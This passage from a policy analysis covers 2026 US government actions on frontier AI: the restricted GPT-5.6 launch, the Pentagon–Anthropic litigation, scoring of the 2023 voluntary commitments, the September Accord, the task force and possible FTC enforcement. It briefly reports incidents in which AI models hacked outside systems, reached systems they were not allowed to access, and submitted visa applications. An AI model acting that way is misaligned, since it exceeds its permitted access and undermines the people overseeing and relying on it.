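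The officials cited no statute and threatened no penalty, but OpenAI did as they asked. On June 26 it gave around 20 companies access to GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and it made the model generally available on July 9.

Axios wrote that the government had approved the companies, but OpenAI wrote only that their participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI was just keeping officials informed.

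OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* is good evidence that the request changed what the company did. It says that OpenAI limited the launch at the government's request, and that the company does not want "this kind of government access process" to become the default because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. A company trying to flatter the White House would have left out that objection. However, the announcement also cites the jump in the model's abilities and the limits of the tests as reasons for a phased release, so OpenAI might have staged the launch in some form anyway, with partners of its own choosing.

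Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before June 12, so fear of a similar letter can't explain all of its cooperation, but it may well explain why the company accepted a limit it disliked. According to S&P Global, Kessler said at the July hearing that companies now understood that BIS could restrict their models if they ignored the process in the June order.

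### No standard for the next model

Neither case gave other developers a rule to follow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on the day of the GPT-5.6 launch, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. When a Republican asked about rulemaking, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

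Officials have a serious argument for acting by letter, which is that it is much faster than making a rule. BIS took most of a year just to propose its reporting rule, but it sent the letter to Anthropic three days after the models came out. If the flaw had been as dangerous as officials believed, a rule would have come too late. An emergency justifies acting before giving reasons, but the reasons should follow once it has passed. Commerce could have published its findings in July, with the technical details removed.

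Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could turn the letter into a standard by publishing the technical features that make a model a concern. BIS could do so under its temporary category for items it has not yet classified. Every developer would then know in advance whether it needed a license.

Anthropic proposed a scale for judging how serious a workaround is, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale measures how much the workaround adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June flaw would have scored low on the first measure. A shared scale would give officials and companies a concrete basis for debate, but the companies drafting it sell the models, so the government would need to check the scores itself.

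A standard would also reassure foreign customers. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, warned in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls encourage buyers to switch suppliers and encourage other countries to develop their own, as happened with satellites and night vision equipment. A German hospital that lost Fable 5 overnight has a reason to consider a Chinese model it can download and keep. But Reinsch also thought that uncontrolled access was dangerous and that no technical fix would be permanent.

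### Purchasing terms on "woke AI"

The president is on firmer legal ground when the government is the customer, since any buyer can decide what to buy. Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology to keep out. Contracts must require compliance, and if an agency cancels one because the supplier broke these terms and did not fix the problem, the supplier pays for removing the system.

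The Office of Management and Budget turned this into purchasing rules in December 2025. Its memo, M-26-04, told agencies to obtain basic documents from suppliers, including an acceptable use policy and a model card or something similar, and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures.

These terms do only a little for safety. Officials who rely on a model are better off if its answers acknowledge uncertainty, and a model card may contain safety test results. But the two principles don't cover hacking, biological weapons, stolen weights or loss of human control. The leading developers were already publishing most of the documents, so they could meet much of the requirement with existing paperwork.

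### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which would have overridden both prohibitions. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) covers the dispute through the appeals court's opinion.

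The administration could buy from another company, and OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours of the first measures against Anthropic. But Trump also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The General Services Administration canceled a contract that had given many agencies access to Claude. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic told a court that the measures also put hundreds of millions of dollars in private contracts at risk.

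Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes.

| | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The ban across all agencies, the ban on contractors, and a designation under a defense purchasing law | The exclusion of Claude from the department's systems under a 2018 supply chain law |
| First ruling | March 26: suspended the designation | April 8: left the exclusion in force |
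| Main ruling | August 27: the measures were illegal | September 25: the exclusion was lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| What came next | The government was expected to fight the ruling | Anthropic asked for a rehearing; no decision by November 20 |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the evidence behind the measures "slim". Lin wrote that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model (Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

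The appeals court in Washington considered a narrower measure and reached the opposite result. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in its own information systems. In its April ruling, the court had weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war.

The two main rulings are compatible. The department may keep Claude out of its own systems, but the administration may not ban Anthropic across the whole government or forbid contractors to deal with it. Government lawyers had backed away from the broadest version of the contractor ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records their assurance that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

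The appeals court's decision may matter well beyond Anthropic. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic argues similarly in its request for a rehearing that companies could now be punished for refusing the department's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in the executive branch's favor in three major cases since 2018.

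### Whether "any lawful use" is a safety term

This dispute was about safety, but the government was using its purchasing power to remove a developer's limits. The case for the government's position is that elected officials, unlike a software supplier, answer to voters for how the military fights, and that a commander needs to know a system will not refuse a lawful task in the middle of an operation. The case for Anthropic's limits is that a developer knows its model's failures better than the buyer does, and that a legal use can still be reckless if the model makes mistakes that nobody can catch in time.

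A contract could answer both concerns, for example by letting the department decide on lawful uses while requiring reliability tests and a human decision before a weapon fires. "Any lawful use" by itself requires neither the tests nor the human decision, and leaves every safeguard to existing law and the department's own rules.

Anthropic resisted the pressure, kept both prohibitions and went to court. It was able to do so because the Defense Department was one customer among many and investors valued the company at close to $1 trillion. It could not resist the June letter in the same way, which threatened criminal penalties and cut off everyone's access to its newest models. A smaller developer that depends on military contracts would find it harder to refuse, and after the September ruling it has to consider that a limit written for safety reasons could get its products excluded.

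## Companies' pledges to the White House

Anthropic made its June 2026 promises to the Commerce Department while its newest models were off the market. AI companies have made other safety promises to the White House under much less pressure. Sixteen companies signed a set of commitments with the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, and six signed the Accord with Trump in September 2026. Neither document sets a penalty for breaking it. Researchers who checked the first set found public evidence that companies had kept, on average, a little over half of the commitments. The first dates under the Accord fall on December 31, 2026.

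### The eight commitments of 2023

Biden's officials obtained the first commitments in July 2023, three months before he signed the 2023 order, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues later checked each commitment using yes-or-no indicators. The last column of the table shows how many they used for each.

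| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Test models, internally and with outsiders, for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons | 3 |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards | 4 |
| Security of model weights | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | 3 |
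| Reports from outsiders | Offer bounties or prizes to people who find flaws | 2 |
| Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made a sound or an image | 4 |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests | 7 |
| Research on risks to society | Support safety research, privacy and the protection of children | 4 |
| Society's greatest challenges | Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education | 3 |

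Some of these pledges are much easier to keep than others. Almost any AI company can point to a project on health or education, but protecting model weights from a determined thief is expensive.

The July version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it covered no product then on sale. A company some way behind the leaders might never have built a model that qualified. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best.

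The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order did not cancel the commitments, because the companies had made them separately. But nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them.

### Scoring the companies

Wang and her three co-authors, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, divided the commitments into 30 indicators, copied word for word, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got one point if its own public documents, up to December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if they didn't. The researchers read blog posts, technical reports, model cards and company policies, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They excluded news reports and leaks, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

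OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff, which may explain part of its low score. The average was 54 percent in the version of the paper published in the proceedings of a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society; other versions give slightly different averages.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced models. Companies that signed early generally scored higher than those that signed late.

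Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The average works out to about 8 of 48 possible points, all earned by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Why the scores can't show that the pledge worked

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, but a company can protect its weights well without publishing anything about it. Describing a program for catching disloyal employees may even help them evade it. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledged all this but argued that public disclosure was still a fair test of promises made publicly.

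The study's most alarming figure, 17 percent, is therefore probably also its least reliable measure of what companies did. The White House had asked companies with very different businesses to sign the same text, and some of those that scored zero also had few weights to protect because they mostly did not develop their own models.

High scores, by contrast, could overstate a company's compliance. A company could earn a point by publishing a description of a good practice, and the researchers could not check from outside whether its staff followed it.

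Even a perfect measure of the companies' conduct would not show that the pledge caused it. The researchers did not score the companies as of June 2023, before the first signatures, so there is no baseline. Their search tool covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first signatures, so companies may have earned some points for work they finished before signing. The large developers also had more safety staff and public attention than the other signatories, so they might have scored higher than the others even without a pledge.

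Comparing companies that signed with those that did not would help show whether the pledges changed their behavior, but most of the leading American developers signed. xAI, the main exception, published no safety report on Grok-2 in 2024, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all reported on new models. Signing may have led the others to publish, but the evidence fits equally well with the idea that companies already inclined to publish were the ones willing to sign.

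Wang and colleagues wanted future pledges to be more precise, to suit each company's role, and to let the public check them. They suggested, for example, that each company publish a report six months after signing, explaining what it had done and whether it would have done so without the pledge.

### The Accord of September 29, 2026

The next major pledge came from the industry itself. Trump and company executives signed it at the White House on September 29. Mark Zuckerberg began thinking about it the week before, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Zuckerberg talked there with the House speaker, Mike Johnson, and later sent a draft to other executives, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for the pledge, and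 administration officials reportedly helped with the wording.

Six companies signed the Accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the 2023 commitments but did not sign this time, though the heads of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the lunch. xAI, which had not signed in 2023, has the weakest record of publishing safety documents among the large developers.

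The text fits on one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and the company should make sure that its models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways.
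2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone in the first three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks organize their risk management in much the same way. The arrangement can help when a company's engineers know about a problem and its directors do not, which was a concern that day. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report, published during an OpenAI product launch on September 29, that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed tests in which their models reached systems they were not supposed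 to access.

But the four layers specify who checks the controls and don't limit risk. A company could set up all four, learn from its auditor that a model was dangerous, report this to the board committee and release the model anyway. The 2023 commitments were more specific about what companies would do, such as testing for biological dangers with outside help or watermarking images.

The Accord has no penalties, and it had no dates when it was signed. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The signatories agreed to keep meeting to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

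In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. They quoted two critics. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

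The same day, Trump signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" in government documents. The order did not change the legal definition of AI or make the companies' promises legally binding. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* explains that the new term covers everything the existing statute counts as AI: any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set. This includes programs that recommend films. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) therefore warned readers in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the Accord's title refers to AI in general.

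### The task force

On October 4, Trump announced a group called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks among its members. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, is one of the vice chairs.

The group has to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It adopted its charter on October 15, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). If the 120 days run from that date, the report is due on February 12, 2027. The task force also commissioned the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological risks, and the control of models.

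*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that an accident had already prompted the task force's first "action". A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. By mid-October the group had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

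Congress has passed no incident-reporting law for AI developers, so the warning's force depends on what else the officials behind it can do to a company. They can do a good deal, since the June letter to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI had shown that the administration would act against a model without new legislation. The task force may also have an advantage over the 2023 commitments, because somebody now has the job of asking the companies what they have done.

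### The dates agreed on December 3

The task force met the six companies on December 3, and the White House published a list of dates that evening. The table combines the September text with the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Promise in the Accord | Step agreed in December | Date | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | December 31, 2026 | How soon the controls must work |
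| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | January 31, 2027 | What the minimum is |
| Internal team | Form the team | December 31, 2026 | Its size, and whether it can stop a release |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | December 31, 2026 | Who counts as independent, what the auditor may see, and when it must finish |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

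The dates are an improvement because from January 1 a company that has done nothing will have to say that it is late. In October it could still say it was working on the Accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", though the same report calls the Accord nonbinding.

Some of the wording is weaker than "deadline" suggests. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by January 31, so a company that tries and fails will have kept that promise. The standards for the controls are "internal", which apparently leaves each company to write its own.

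The order of the steps is also odd. The auditors should be in place a month before the companies must finish the standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so a committee that meets in mid-January could learn that its company has hired the right people but not yet whether their work is useful.

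Outsiders will know even less, because the White House statement provides for a public announcement of the roadmap but does not mention publishing the auditor's name or findings. By the standard Wang and colleagues proposed, the December dates make the pledge more precise but barely easier for the public to verify. The Accord also repeats the earlier mistake of giving different kinds of businesses the same text. Nvidia trains models, but it mainly sells chips, and its own models probably don't pose most of the danger.

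### Whether the auditor pledge adds anything

Two of the six signatories had announced outside assessors before they accepted the December date. On October 15 Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the testing group METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

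OpenAI followed in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed area of work. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Either arrangement seems to go further than the Accord requires. The December 31 deadline probably changes little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which may be able to meet it without hiring anyone new because the Accord accepts an "evaluator" in place of an auditor.

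Both companies announced the arrangements after signing the Accord, but that is weak evidence that the Accord caused them. Anthropic's announcement came 16 days after the lunch, and such access probably takes longer than that to negotiate and prepare. METR had also worked with both companies before, and had published a joint analysis of OpenAI's Hugging Face accident by late August, a month before anyone drafted the Accord. Both companies had other reasons to invite outsiders in. They had been through a summer of embarrassing incidents, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors who read in its prospectus that AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" may want an independent check.

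Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are a better test because they had announced nothing comparable. If all four appoint auditors in the last days of December, the date will very likely be the reason. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. If they bring in similar auditors at about the same time, customers, insurers or foreign regulators may have been pushing the whole industry to do so. If only the signatories do, the case that the Accord caused the change will be much stronger.

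Hiring an auditor may still change little inside a company. METR's staff at Anthropic can look at a great deal and publish what they find. Another company could keep its promise by paying a consulting firm to confirm that it has a written policy, and both arrangements count equally under the December wording. An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits also has a reason to be lenient. American law addresses this problem in financial auditing with independence rules and inspections of audit firms, but no such system exists for auditors of AI models.

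Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because bank examiners work for the government and banks have to let them in, while METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company agreed to it. California's disclosure law comes closer to requiring outside evaluation, but a company can comply with its rule on outside evaluators by reporting that none took part.

### Whether the government can punish a broken pledge

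No official can fine a company for breaking the Accord. But the FTC may be able to act against a company that misleads people about keeping it, because the FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices covers voluntary promises.

The FTC has enforced voluntary pledges in this way before. From 2016 to 2020, companies could choose to join Privacy Shield, an arrangement for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. The FTC brought a number of cases against companies that publicly claimed to follow Privacy Shield's rules but didn't.

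To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company made a claim or omission likely to mislead customers who were acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC would have a fairly strong case against a company that announced it had hired an independent auditor when the auditor was its own subsidiary, especially if the company had used the announcement to sell its model to hospitals. A company that misses a pledged date and says so has misled nobody. Most of the likely failures fall between these two cases, such as a weak audit or a committee that meets for ten minutes. The pledges' vague wording protects the company in all of them, because it is very hard to prove that controls were not "robust".

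The commission would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. The companies made the promise to the president, and few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's board committees, though business customers might care more.

The FTC is already looking into the safety practices of two signatories. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs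 and changes to how it designs its models.

The inquiry began in the summer, so a breach of the Accord cannot have prompted it. It matters for the Accord because it suggests that the commission regards a developer's handling of safety as a consumer protection issue. If the commission brings a case over what Anthropic or OpenAI told the public about safeguards, the other signatories will have to describe auditors and controls more carefully, and might say less about them.

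Ferguson helps oversee the Accord and also leads the FTC, which could sue companies over false claims about it. His two positions make a lawsuit more plausible and give the companies reason to take his questions seriously. They also make a lawsuit harder to trust, because he could pursue a company the president dislikes and overlook the same failure at one the president favors. The FTC would also have to explain why it was suing over promises that Trump had presented as voluntary.

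The immediate punishment would probably be mild, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order against repeating the deception, and then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. But its privacy orders have often required companies to undergo outside assessments for 20 years. If the FTC imposed that requirement on a company that lied about its auditor, the company would have a legal duty to be audited, which the Accord does not impose on anyone.
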